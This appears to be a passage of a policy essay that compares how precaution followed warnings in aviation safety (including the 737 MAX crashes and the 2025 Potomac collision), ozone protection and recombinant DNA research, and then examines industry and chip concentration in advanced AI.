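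Fatality risk, unlike the accident rate, counts deaths in full planeloads, so an accident that kills half the people aboard counts as half. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 American airline accidents that destroyed an aircraft or killed someone, which together amount to 13.9 full planeloads. With a total this small, one or two bad crashes can change the result considerably. The 1990s baseline also included an unusually deadly 30 months with 841 deaths, or about 336 a year, compared with an average of 176 a year in GAO's figures for 1988 to 1997. Deaths would probably have fallen somewhat afterward even without new measures.

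A bigger difficulty is that flying was already getting safer. Werfelman (2024) reports a study by American researchers that found the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has roughly halved every decade for five decades. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the study's worldwide figures.

| Period | Risk of death per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
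| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

If American risk would have halved in CAST's first decade anyway, 50 of every 100 expected deaths would have remained. An 83 percent reduction leaves 17, so the additional improvement is roughly 33 of the 83 points, or about two-fifths. Not all of that is due to CAST, since the FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations. But the calculation may also understate CAST's effect, because earlier safety programmes helped to create the long trend, and it might have slowed without new ones. American airlines had already made the easiest improvements, which could explain why their accident rate had stopped falling.

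Testing the measures one at a time can't settle the matter either because, as GAO pointed out, fatal accidents are too rare. In 2000 GAO found that only one of the five teams then implementing measures had developed a way to judge whether they worked.

There is much better evidence for an older measure. In 1975, after the crash of Flight 514, the FAA ordered airlines to install a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Weener reports that American airlines had been flying several aircraft a year into terrain until then. The number fell to zero and stayed there for years. Coincidence is unlikely because the drop was so large and was confined to the type of accident the device was meant to prevent. But early versions gave so many false alarms that pilots would stop to check their instruments when they had only seconds to climb.

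### Why airlines and manufacturers cooperated

Crashes frighten passengers far more than one would expect from the number of crashes alone. Barnett and Wang describe a survey in which American news editors ranked the explosion of TWA Flight 800 as the biggest story of 1996 and the ValuJet crash as the fifth biggest. Robert Crandall, the chairman of American Airlines, told the White House Commission, "We would like the public to take safety and security as a given."

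Accidents are also expensive. Airlines and manufacturers may have to compensate victims' families, and insurers cover much of the loss but recover it through premiums. CAST estimated that the risk of accidents cost American airlines an average of $90 per flight, or about $1.05 billion a year. It expected its plan to reduce this to $32 per flight, saving more than $670 million a year. Even if the estimate was several times too high, the savings would still have covered the cost of the plan.

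These costs give an airline a reason to invest in its own safety. It also has a reason to help competitors avoid crashes, because airlines share a reputation. Suppose one airline's crash costs each of its competitors $20 million because frightened people fly less. A warning that lowers a competitor's chance of crashing by one percentage point is then worth $200,000 to the airline that shares it. If passengers switched to other airlines after a crash instead, those airlines would gain from it and have a commercial reason to withhold the warning. Sharing therefore makes business sense only if a crash damages confidence in flying generally. Manufacturers have a similar interest, since airlines order fewer aircraft when fewer people fly.

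The same incentives had existed for years without always producing action. In December 1996, seven months after a cargo-hold fire brought down the ValuJet flight, most major American airlines volunteered to install smoke detectors in their cargo holds. The White House Commission praised this as an example of partnership but noted that the announcement broke a deadlock that had lasted most of a decade. Boeing likewise agreed in January 1997 to modify the rudders on hundreds of its 737s, before the government had finished a rule requiring it.

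Liability gives companies a reason to prevent crashes, but it can also discourage them from cooperating and from creating records that a court could use against them. The Commission concluded that people and companies would not provide safety data if doing so could reveal trade secrets, threaten jobs, lead to penalties or expose them to lawsuits. Congress had recently passed a law to protect certain data from public disclosure if companies gave it to the FAA voluntarily. CAST's members adopted a similar rule and shared sensitive data only with the owner's consent. Companies were more willing to contribute under these rules, but passengers and independent researchers could not check much of the evidence behind the decisions.

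## The 737 MAX and the 2025 Washington collision

The FAA had plenty of warning before the two worst recent failures of American aviation safety. It had calculated that the 737 MAX was likely to keep crashing, but left the aircraft in service until the next crash. It also had years of records showing helicopters and airliners passing very close near Washington, but changed the helicopter route only after the 2025 collision.

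### How the 737 MAX reached service

The 737 MAX is an update of a 1960s design, with larger engines mounted further forward. At steep angles these engines tend to push the nose up more than those on earlier 737s. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. MCAS measured the angle with a single sensor. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the nose down in normal flight, and do it again seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

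Good Morning America reported that the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. Boeing had some warning of the danger, because one of its test pilots had run an MCAS scenario in which a ten-second delay in responding was "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee's report.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, but it had not checked the whole design itself. It authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. This saves the agency from hiring engineers to repeat the manufacturer's work, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know the aircraft best. But these employees depend on the manufacturer for pay and promotion.

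In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of transparency, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The report, written by Democratic staff, criticizes the FAA for more than delegating work to Boeing. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) highlights its finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest. If that is right, returning all the work to government employees would not have been enough, because their managers could still have set their conclusions aside.

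### Why the aircraft kept flying

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. The FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the nose kept pitching down, and Boeing began work on new software.

Within weeks, the FAA also estimated that the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years if MCAS was left unchanged. The public learned of this only in December 2019, when House Democrats released the analysis.

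The estimate of fifteen crashes in 45 years, or one every three years, covered the whole fleet Boeing expected to build, and airlines had received only a small part of it. If a tenth of that fleet was flying, the same risk per aircraft would imply one crash in 30 years, or about a 1 in 60 chance of a crash during a six-month wait for new software. An official who reasoned this way could have thought the wait tolerable, especially when grounding the aircraft would be expensive for airlines and for Boeing.

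The same arithmetic should have made officials doubt the estimate. One 737 MAX had already crashed within 19 months of certification. At a rate of one crash in 30 years, the chance of that was about 5 percent at most. The FAA presumably expected pilots to cope better once its directive had warned them, but this was untested, and the pilots also had to deal with many other alarms.

In March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 people aboard, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did.

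The American grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot overpower the pilots. The FAA also required simulator training. Boeing could have made all of these changes before the first crash.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law still let the FAA delegate certification work to company employees, but gave the agency more control over which employees could do it. It also set penalties for managers who interfere with those employees and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. These provisions address the conflict of interest at the manufacturer more directly than the pressure inside the FAA. Their effect is hard to measure because manufacturers seldom seek approval for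 a new airliner.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on Route 4, an FAA helicopter route. American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, was approaching Reagan National Airport from the south. To make room for departures, the controller had asked the jet's crew to switch to runway 33, whose approach crosses the river above Route 4.

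A helicopter at the route's 200-foot limit, over the river's eastern bank, would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to that runway, according to the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington* (2025). The gap would shrink if the helicopter strayed from the bank. The Army crew was flying above the limit, partly because nobody had clearly told its pilots how large their altimeters' errors could be. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people aboard.

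The arrangement depended on the helicopter's pilots seeing the jet and avoiding it. They told the controller they had it in sight when it was 6.5 nautical miles away and one of several sets of lights in the dark, but they had probably not identified it. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet. They missed the key words because one of them had pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds.

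### The warnings before the collision

NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) assembles records from several reporting and tracking systems.

| Record | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 events |
| The same, less than 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 events |
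| Airline pilots' voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports |
| The FAA's automated reports of possible risk near the airport | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 reports |
| Helicopter flights above the altitude limit at some point on the northern part of Route 4 | January 2024 to January 2025 | 260 of 523 flights |

One figure of 85 comes from radar and the other from pilots, so the match is a coincidence. The larger count, 15,214, is about 1.6 percent of the airport's 944,179 airline take-offs and landings in the period. Many of these encounters were probably routine and legal rather than near-collisions, because no minimum distance applies once a helicopter pilot reports seeing an airliner and the controller approves. The 85 closest events, about two a month, are stronger evidence of danger.

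The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs the control towers, had access to most of this information. A programme through which the FAA and airlines share safety data also had records of how close aircraft came to each other, but it was not actively monitoring them. PSA could see its own pilots' reports and some cockpit alerts, but not the records of the distance between aircraft. The Army knew least. It did not take part in the data-sharing programme or use its helicopters' flight data to look for safety problems, and pilots in the brigade concerned had filed no hazard reports in the previous year.

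### Why nobody acted

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, presented the Board's analysis to Congress two weeks after the Board adopted the report. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) explained that FAA reviewers had mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, not how likely a collision was. They classified none of the 874 automated reports as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close", which made it hard to compare airports or spot a trend.

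One common measure would have made Reagan National look safer than it was. Airliners carry a system that orders pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is on a collision course. Near Reagan National it issued 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7, and a ranking by these orders would have placed the airport 114th out of 257. But on descent the system gives no orders below 900 feet, to avoid false alarms near the ground, and Route 4 ran far below that height.

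The controllers recognised the danger. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a group at the tower proposed moving or eliminating the part of Route 4 beside the airport. The group repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA had not adopted it. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but it refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

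Other opportunities were missed. FAA rules required an annual review of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of any such review for Washington. In 2023 the centre that guides aircraft towards the airport asked for fewer arrivals per hour. A manager there said the request went no higher because it was "too political".

Closing the route would disrupt the work of police, the Coast Guard and other government services that used it, and keeping helicopters further from airliners would delay flights at a crowded airport. On 14 March 2025 the FAA announced that it was permanently closing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport (FAA, 2025). This was three days after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB and just over six weeks after the collision, but more than a decade after the controllers first asked for a change.

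### The Board's findings and the changes since

In January 2026 the NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). Its statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, and its failure to review the route or act on recommendations about it. The statement also attributes the collision to the helicopter crew, the overloaded tower team, the reliance on pilots seeing one another, and the Army's failure to tell pilots about altimeter errors.

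The Board wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly tell operators when their aircraft have been involved in one. Telling operators could help at little cost. Most never found out that their aircraft had triggered collision-avoidance orders in airliners, but one helicopter operator that did find out changed its procedures.

In its most expensive recommendations, the Board asks that aircraft in busy airspace carry receivers that pick up the positions other aircraft broadcast and give the crew audible alerts. In a simulation of the accident, the jet's crew would have received its first alert 59 seconds before the collision, compared with about 19 seconds in the real flight. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA told the Board that it would not pursue further requirements for this technology. After the collision, a senior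 FAA official testified that the agency supported requiring the receivers. The Board can only make recommendations, so a requirement would take a new FAA rule or an act of Congress.

The FAA has made some changes on its own authority. By January 2026 it had removed Routes 4 and 6 from the helicopter charts and redrawn several helicopter zones to keep traffic apart. It also announced a single safety management system for the whole agency.

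### Collecting, analysing and acting

An organisation can fail at collecting warnings, analysing them or acting on them. The Army barely collected any information about close encounters, so its safety staff had nothing to analyse. The FAA collected a lot of this information near Washington but did not use it to estimate the risk of a collision. With the 737 MAX, the FAA did estimate the risk, but then relied on pilots to manage the danger while Boeing worked on a fix.

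Confidential reporting mainly helps collect warnings. Some controllers felt comfortable filing reports, and they filed 520 about the airport between 2011 and 2023. More such reports would probably not have saved Flight 5342, because officials had already received the controllers' specific proposal to move the route.

Acting on a warning requires someone with the power to impose a disruptive change and enough independence to do so. The NTSB is independent but cannot order changes. The FAA can order them, but its Air Traffic Organization also has to keep traffic moving, so a safer route or fewer arrivals would make its job harder. Since 2004, the FAA has had a separate office to oversee the Air Traffic Organization, but that office did not prevent the collision. Some FAA staff told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety problems.

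A duty to respond to warnings might help even without a new agency. If the FAA had been required to answer the controllers' proposal in writing by a deadline, an official would have had to defend leaving the route where it was. The duty could not apply to every warning, since NASA's reporting system alone receives thousands of reports a month. It would make more sense for the few hazards that analysts or experienced staff judge most serious.

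### How much two failures show

Flying is still extremely safe. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, puts the risk of death at about 1 in 100 million each time a passenger boards a commercial aircraft in the United States, according to Newsday. If people board 900 million times a year, that is about nine deaths annually. The Washington collision was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001. The accidents in this section are a biased sample of warnings, because hazards fixed in time, like the mismatched charts at Gipper, rarely become news.

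This is good evidence against the claim that aviation's warning system does not work. But the American figure is a poor guide to the 737 MAX. Although the FAA had certified the aircraft, both crashes involved foreign airlines outside the United States. The worldwide risk in 2018 to 2022, which includes both crashes, was about seven times the American figure, though still lower than in earlier decades.

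A low average can also hide one dangerous route. The 85 closest encounters near Washington all ended without a collision. That record alone could not rule out a collision risk of about 1 in 28 per encounter, by the same calculation that applied to harmless DNA experiments. At 26 such encounters a year, that would mean nearly one collision a year. The true risk was surely much lower, because helicopters had used the area for years without hitting an airliner, but the lack of a crash was weak evidence that 75 feet of separation was enough.

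## Which features did the work

Despite good evidence and a small number of decision-makers, the FAA did not move the helicopter route near Washington before the 2025 collision. How much did causal evidence, a concentrated industry and the other two features contribute in the cases where people did act in time?

The table below judges each feature as it stood when people made the decision, because successes tend to look easy afterwards. Benedick (1999) complained of "revisionists" who, irritated by the deadlock over climate change, dismissed the Montreal Protocol as an easy victory. It had not looked easy in 1979, when the Rand Corporation, a research institute, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences each estimated how far the United States could cut its use of CFCs at any price. Rand estimated 25 percent and the Academy committee 50 percent, according to Edward Parson's *The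 Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* in Issues in Science and Technology. Within about 15 years of the treaty, the world had cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 percent.

Response times run from the first public warning to the decision, not to the date when a limit took effect.

| Episode | Available substitute | Concentrated industry | Self-restraint by scientists | Causal evidence | Time to first control | Time to binding control |
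|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol bans, 1975–78 | On sale | Yes | No | Mechanism supported, no loss observed | 1 year | Under 4 years |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Known, but not ready for refrigeration | Yes | No | Incomplete | 13 years | 13 years |
| Full CFC phase-out, 1988–92 | Close to market | Yes | No | Strong | 14 years | 16 years |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | No | Yes, among funders and suppliers | Yes | None | 10 months | Under 3 years |
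| Aviation Safety Reporting System, 1976 | Not needed | Yes | No | Strong | 16 years | None |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team, 1997 | Not needed | Yes | No | Strong for past accidents | 5 years | None |

The three ozone rows share one warning, Molina and Rowland's paper of June 1974. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, points out that it got little publicity until the American Chemical Society's national conference in September, but those three months hardly matter here compared with other choices of starting point. Aviation reporting took 16 years from the 1958 hearings, where people asked for a national system, but only seven from the Air Force's 1967 query about approach clearances. Counting the phase-out from the Ozone Trends Panel's report of March 1988, instead of the 1974 paper, cuts the time to a binding decision from 16 years to just over two.

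"Binding" also means different things across the cases. The figure for aerosols is for federal rules, although Oregon had banned the sprays within about a year. The figure for recombinant DNA is for NIH's guidelines, which bound only institutions that took its money. Both aviation programmes are still voluntary, although the FAA has made binding rules about particular hazards.

### Available substitutes

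The aerosol bans came about largely because substitutes were already on sale. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, agrees that low technical barriers let the industry convert quickly.

Refrigeration was different. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, gave up, and restarted the work only in 1986. After the treaty it committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. Thirteen producers from around the world also agreed to share the testing of new compounds for toxicity and environmental effects. In 1988, commercial-scale production of HFC-134a, the leading candidate for refrigerators, was not expected before 1993. A year later DuPont announced that it would start production by the end of 1990.

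The forecast moved forward by more than two years within about a year of the treaty, so the treaty probably contributed to the change. Companies may also have been too pessimistic beforehand, since producers that wanted to avoid limits had a reason to say that substitutes were far off. The Rand and Academy studies relied heavily on information from industry, which may be why their estimates were so low.

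Falkner argues that companies' technical choices in turn shaped the later rules. DuPont and France's Atochem expanded production of HCFCs while developing HFCs, whereas Britain's ICI moved more decisively into HFCs. American and European negotiators then disagreed about how soon to end the use of HCFCs. Most Europeans pressed for earlier dates, but France, the home of Atochem, did not. This match between company strategy and national position is good evidence that producers influenced which chemicals governments restricted and how fast. It is weaker evidence about why governments acted at all, because the producers resumed serious research only when they expected limits.

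The ozone treaty had a ten-year timetable, so a believable prospect of substitutes was enough. The biologists of 1974 acted without even that prospect, since the weakened bacteria that would make their experiments safer did not yet exist. Aviation hardly needed substitutes, because nobody was asking airlines to give up flying and most of the measures, such as warning devices and training, were additions to it.

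### Concentrated industries

Every episode in the table involved a concentrated industry, so without a scattered industry for comparison, we cannot tell whether concentration mattered. The history of CFCs offers a partial test, because roughly the same companies made them in 1980, when controls had stalled, and in 1987, when governments agreed to cut them. Concentration may have been necessary for the treaty, but it cannot explain why governments agreed when they did.

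Parson describes how industry concentration could help. In an industry with few producers, high barriers to entry, and customers who will buy nearly as much at a higher price, the first company to adopt a cleaner but more expensive method loses business to the others. If they all switch together, none of them loses customers to a rival and the overall cost is small. A treaty or regulation can coordinate the switch, and a dozen companies are much easier to coordinate than ten thousand.

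About 15 companies made the controlled chemicals at the start, according to Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). The International Science Council says that a few companies and sectors dominated both production and use. Falkner, however, found the user industries too diverse to coordinate. They ranged from small refrigerator repair businesses to large electronics manufacturers, and most stayed out of the controversy until after 1987. His account is more convincing because it examines users separately from producers. It also suggests that an industry needs to be concentrated at only one stage, since governments could reach thousands of users by limiting what a few factories sold to them.

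In biology, control was concentrated in research funding. Grace judges that NIH's funding conditions forced almost all biological researchers to follow the 1976 guidelines. But scientists had observed the earlier moratorium without enforcement, so concentrated funding probably mattered more for compliance with the guidelines than for the moratorium. Concentrated control is also not enough to explain why aviation reporting works. One regulator had to waive penalties, but the system also needs thousands of pilots and controllers to each choose to report their own mistakes.

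### Self-restraint by scientists

Recombinant DNA was the only case in which precaution began with researchers restraining their own work. Molina and Rowland could not have done the same for ozone, because they did not make CFCs. Precaution can begin this way only when the people who understand a hazard are also creating it.

It produced the fastest response in the table, although the request was also one of the smallest. Waiting a few months to do certain experiments is much easier than replacing the coolant in the world's refrigerators. Restraint also lasted longer than one might expect after companies entered the field. Grace reports that firms followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety.

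But commercial interest worked against stricter limits. Berg believed that the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in banning the research. He advised publicly funded scientists with concerns to find common cause with the public before companies become involved. This is one participant's view of one case, but it is consistent with the failure of the bills in Congress.

DuPont's 1988 promise to stop making CFCs belongs in a different category because it came from a company facing the prospect of regulation.

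### Causal evidence

In the table, stronger evidence of a hazard mostly went with a slower response. The biologists paused within ten months without any evidence of harm, whereas aviation had wreckage to study and took 16 years to get a reporting system. Evidence is unlikely to have slowed anyone down. The episodes differ in many other ways, above all in what people had to give up, so we can learn little from comparing them about whether evidence drove action.

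Following one hazard over time is more useful. For CFCs, thirteen years of theory and laboratory work led to spray-can bans and an agreement to cut CFCs by half. The Ozone Trends Panel then tied ozone losses to CFCs, and within about two years governments agreed to a full phase-out. Substitutes also improved in those two years, so evidence of ozone loss was not the only cause, but it seems to have done more to tighten controls than to start them.

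The biologists may have acted without evidence because the danger was easy to picture. Grace observes that people at the time called the risks speculative and thought them improbable, but that the scenarios were specific. A scientist with ordinary equipment could create a particular organism within weeks, using a known experiment. Baltimore recalled that participants at Asilomar spent little time on dangers more than five years away, and Grace found no sign that anyone there was preparing for a risk fifteen or more years off. Governments did act on ozone losses that might take many decades. Distant harm therefore does not rule out action, although in that case the product responsible was already in people's bathrooms.

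### Other things the successes had in common

All six episodes began with a narrow step, covering only one use of CFCs, half their production, two types of experiment, honest mistakes by pilots, or one kind of crash. As with concentration, comparing the episodes therefore cannot show whether narrowness mattered. They did differ in how easily people could revise the first step. The American spray-can bans came with only a promise of further rules, and action stalled. The Montreal Protocol was also too weak at first, but its parties could adjust it, a design that IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* calls "cleverly crafted". NIH's 1976 guidelines lacked a similar procedure, which delayed their loosening.

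Of the other candidate features, this one has the best support. But a weak first step may also satisfy everyone, so that no stronger measures follow. If governments had stopped at the Vienna Convention, which required no cuts, people would now cite it as an example of symbolic action.

People who share a technology's risks are probably more willing to cooperate with a safety system once one exists, but sharing the risk does not reliably make them create one. Pilots are on board when their aircraft crashes, and laboratory staff would have been the first to catch an escaped microbe. CFC manufacturers, who faced no more ultraviolet light than anyone else, resisted restrictions for more than a decade. This contrast suggests that personal risk encourages precaution, but people often neglect dangers to themselves, as the careless handling of microbes before Asilomar and the Army pilots' lack of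 hazard reports show.

*Outsiders could check the activity.* The parties to the Montreal Protocol report how much of the chemicals they produce and trade each year, and a committee of ten parties reviews compliance. The Stimson Center acknowledges that inaccurate and late reports have been a problem, and that governments often report their own violations in return for help and extra time. Outsiders have caught other violations, including the illegal use of CFC-11 in China, which the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, helped to expose.

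Outside checks appear to matter more for keeping a control in place than for adopting it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and spent several more years working out its non-compliance procedure, so the procedure cannot explain why they signed. The biologists paused their recombinant DNA experiments without any inspection, but the pause lasted only seven months and was among colleagues who could trust one another. A ban on a profitable chemical has to last for decades among people who have never met.

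### Three explanations of the Montreal Protocol

Scholars have proposed more general explanations of the ozone treaty, each of which puts a different group at the centre.

Haas emphasises the role of experts. Between 1988 and 1990 he interviewed more than thirty-five people in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP is based. He concluded that an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials across several countries, influenced both the timing and the strictness of the controls. Its members supplied information to governments and manufacturers, persuaded individuals, and took over some of the channels through which governments made decisions. He thought their most important influence was on the United States and DuPont, whose choices then changed the situation for everyone else.

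This is plausible because the science was so difficult that officials needed someone to tell them which results to believe. The stratosphere involves at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 processes driven by light, and most models included about 150 of these or fewer. The results also depended heavily on assumptions about sales. Assuming that CFC emissions would grow by 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.2 percent raised the projected health effects by 90 percent.

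It is hard to decide who belonged to the epistemic community. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, lists Molina, Rowland, Cicerone and Farman, but also Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and John Negroponte, his superior at the State Department. If the negotiators were members, the community influenced the American position almost by definition. DuPont is a better test because it initially opposed regulation, and it did change its policy after a review by its own scientists. But several of the same experts had been giving much the same warning since 1974, so their influence must have depended on something that changed in the 1980s.

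In *National Self-interest*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) predict a government's position from how much environmental damage the country faces and how much it would cost to reduce the pollution.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost of cuts | Bystander | Pusher |
| High cost of cuts | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers demand strict rules, draggers resist them, and the other two groups fall in between. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the scheme on the ozone negotiations and on European talks about acid rain. For ozone, the predictions were largely right, and countries accepted stricter rules as the cost of cuts fell. For acid rain, only the pushers behaved as expected. When another researcher applied the scheme to climate policy, 11 of 24 countries acted as predicted. Random guesses among the three responses he allowed for would have been right for about eight.

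The scheme also poorly fits two countries that mattered a great deal in Montreal. The original study classed the United States as an intermediate and West Germany as a dragger, yet both supported large cuts by the end. One reason may be that the scheme ranks countries against one another. A country can have higher costs than others and still gain enormously from acting, as the EPA's figures suggested the United States would. The scheme also leaves out the trade limits that, Barrett argues, made joining worthwhile for countries with less to gain.

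Parson gives most of the credit to the technology panel, which began work in late 1988. Its organisers recruited mainly from companies that bought the chemicals. They excluded CFC producers until 1990 because negotiators distrusted the producers after years of obstruction. Companies sent good engineers because the 50 percent cut threatened their business and they needed help to meet it. Members also learned where the market was heading and earned the respect of experts at rival firms. Each working group included people with competing interests, so that someone would challenge any exaggerated claim.

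The panel often concluded that users could cut further and faster than people had thought, and it was usually right or slightly cautious. Its members also changed what was possible by solving problems together and persuading others in their industries to adopt the solutions. Sabel and Victor give a similar account of learning one industry at a time. The best evidence for this account is a comparison within the treaty's history. Where companies thought they could block further controls, few serious experts took part and the reports were technically weak.

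These explanations are partly compatible. Parson's panel did not exist in 1987, so it can explain the phase-out but not the original agreement. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta explain why governments took different positions, and they accept that vulnerability influences a government only once science has made officials aware of it. Haas's experts could raise governments' estimates of the damage, and the panel could lower their estimates of the cost. The three accounts still disagree about which of these changes was hardest to bring about. Judging by the dates alone, a new understanding of the damage contributed more than falling costs to the treaty, but less to the phase-out.

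### The problem with studying successes

All six episodes are in the table because people took precautions that are widely regarded as successful. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, 80 about concentrated industries and 20 about scattered ones, and governments act in time on one in ten of each. A researcher who studies only the ten successes will find that eight involved concentrated industries and may well conclude that concentration helps, even though the success rate was the same for both kinds of industry.

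The six rows also cover only three separate histories, since three rows concern the same chemicals and two the same industry. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, so three histories are too few to separate their effects. Adding cases where warnings did not lead to timely precaution would help. For example, leaded petrol stayed on sale despite what the European Environment Agency judged to be ample evidence, which suggests that evidence alone does not ensure timely precaution.

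Changes within a single history are more informative, because the companies, the chemistry and most of the people stay the same. Between 1980 and 1986 the CFC industry remained concentrated, DuPont's list of possible substitutes was already public, and the basic mechanism was not in serious doubt. The biggest change for the producers was in their expectation of regulation. Parson considers existing and expected rules the strongest reason for companies to take part in technical assessments. Fear of legislation also helped produce the Asilomar rules.

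The threat of regulation is only part of the explanation, because something has to make officials willing to regulate. Companies also have to expect regulation to pass despite their opposition, as American CFC producers did in 1986 but not in 1980.

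## Substitutes and industry concentration in advanced AI

About 15 companies made the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol first controlled. Advanced AI looks at least as concentrated. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made the highest-scoring models in a spring 2026 comparison by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

Even fewer companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run large models. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and it prints their circuits with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make. Few organisations can afford enough chips to compete. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations in the world, and probably about 30, could assemble enough to train a leading model.

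### How long a lead lasts

The leading developers' position is less secure than the chip makers'. Some rivals publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, or 8 points on its index of general capability. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159.4 three days after Kimi K2.6 came out. The scores are uncertain by several points, so a difference of a month or two means little.

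Other measurements give a longer lag. The table combines findings listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* with tests by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

| Measure | Date | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch's general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| British government's cyber tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
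| Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would turn a four-month lead for closed models into one of nearly eight months. The correction may be too large, because outside hosting companies sometimes run open models badly. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model at the time.

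The CFC producers kept their market position for decades. Making the gases required a chemical plant, and customers had to keep buying more, so limits on production eventually affected every user. An AI developer needs to train a model only once. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model for almost nothing, and shutting down the developer would not remove existing copies. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that users can easily bypass an open model's safeguards because nobody controls access to it.

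If the leading companies stopped advancing for a year while open-weight developers kept improving at their current pace, the open-weight developers would catch up in four to eight months and could spend the rest of the year moving ahead. The strongest open-weight developers are mostly Chinese, so an agreement among American companies would not bind most of them.

The followers are probably less independent than this suggests. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms. Based on the company's nine-month revenue, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. These customers probably include other AI companies that trained their models on Claude's answers. If followers rely on the leaders like this, a pause by the leaders would slow them too, though nobody knows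 by how much.

Chips are a more durable bottleneck, since a new chip factory takes years to build. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed that governments require cloud companies to block training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and that they deny chips to countries that refused to take part. But developers keep learning to do more with less computing. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3.2 model, released in December 2025. That is a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4, yet V3.2 scores 20 points higher. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would have blocked GPT-4 but allowed V3.2. Hausenloy and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed lowering the threshold over time.

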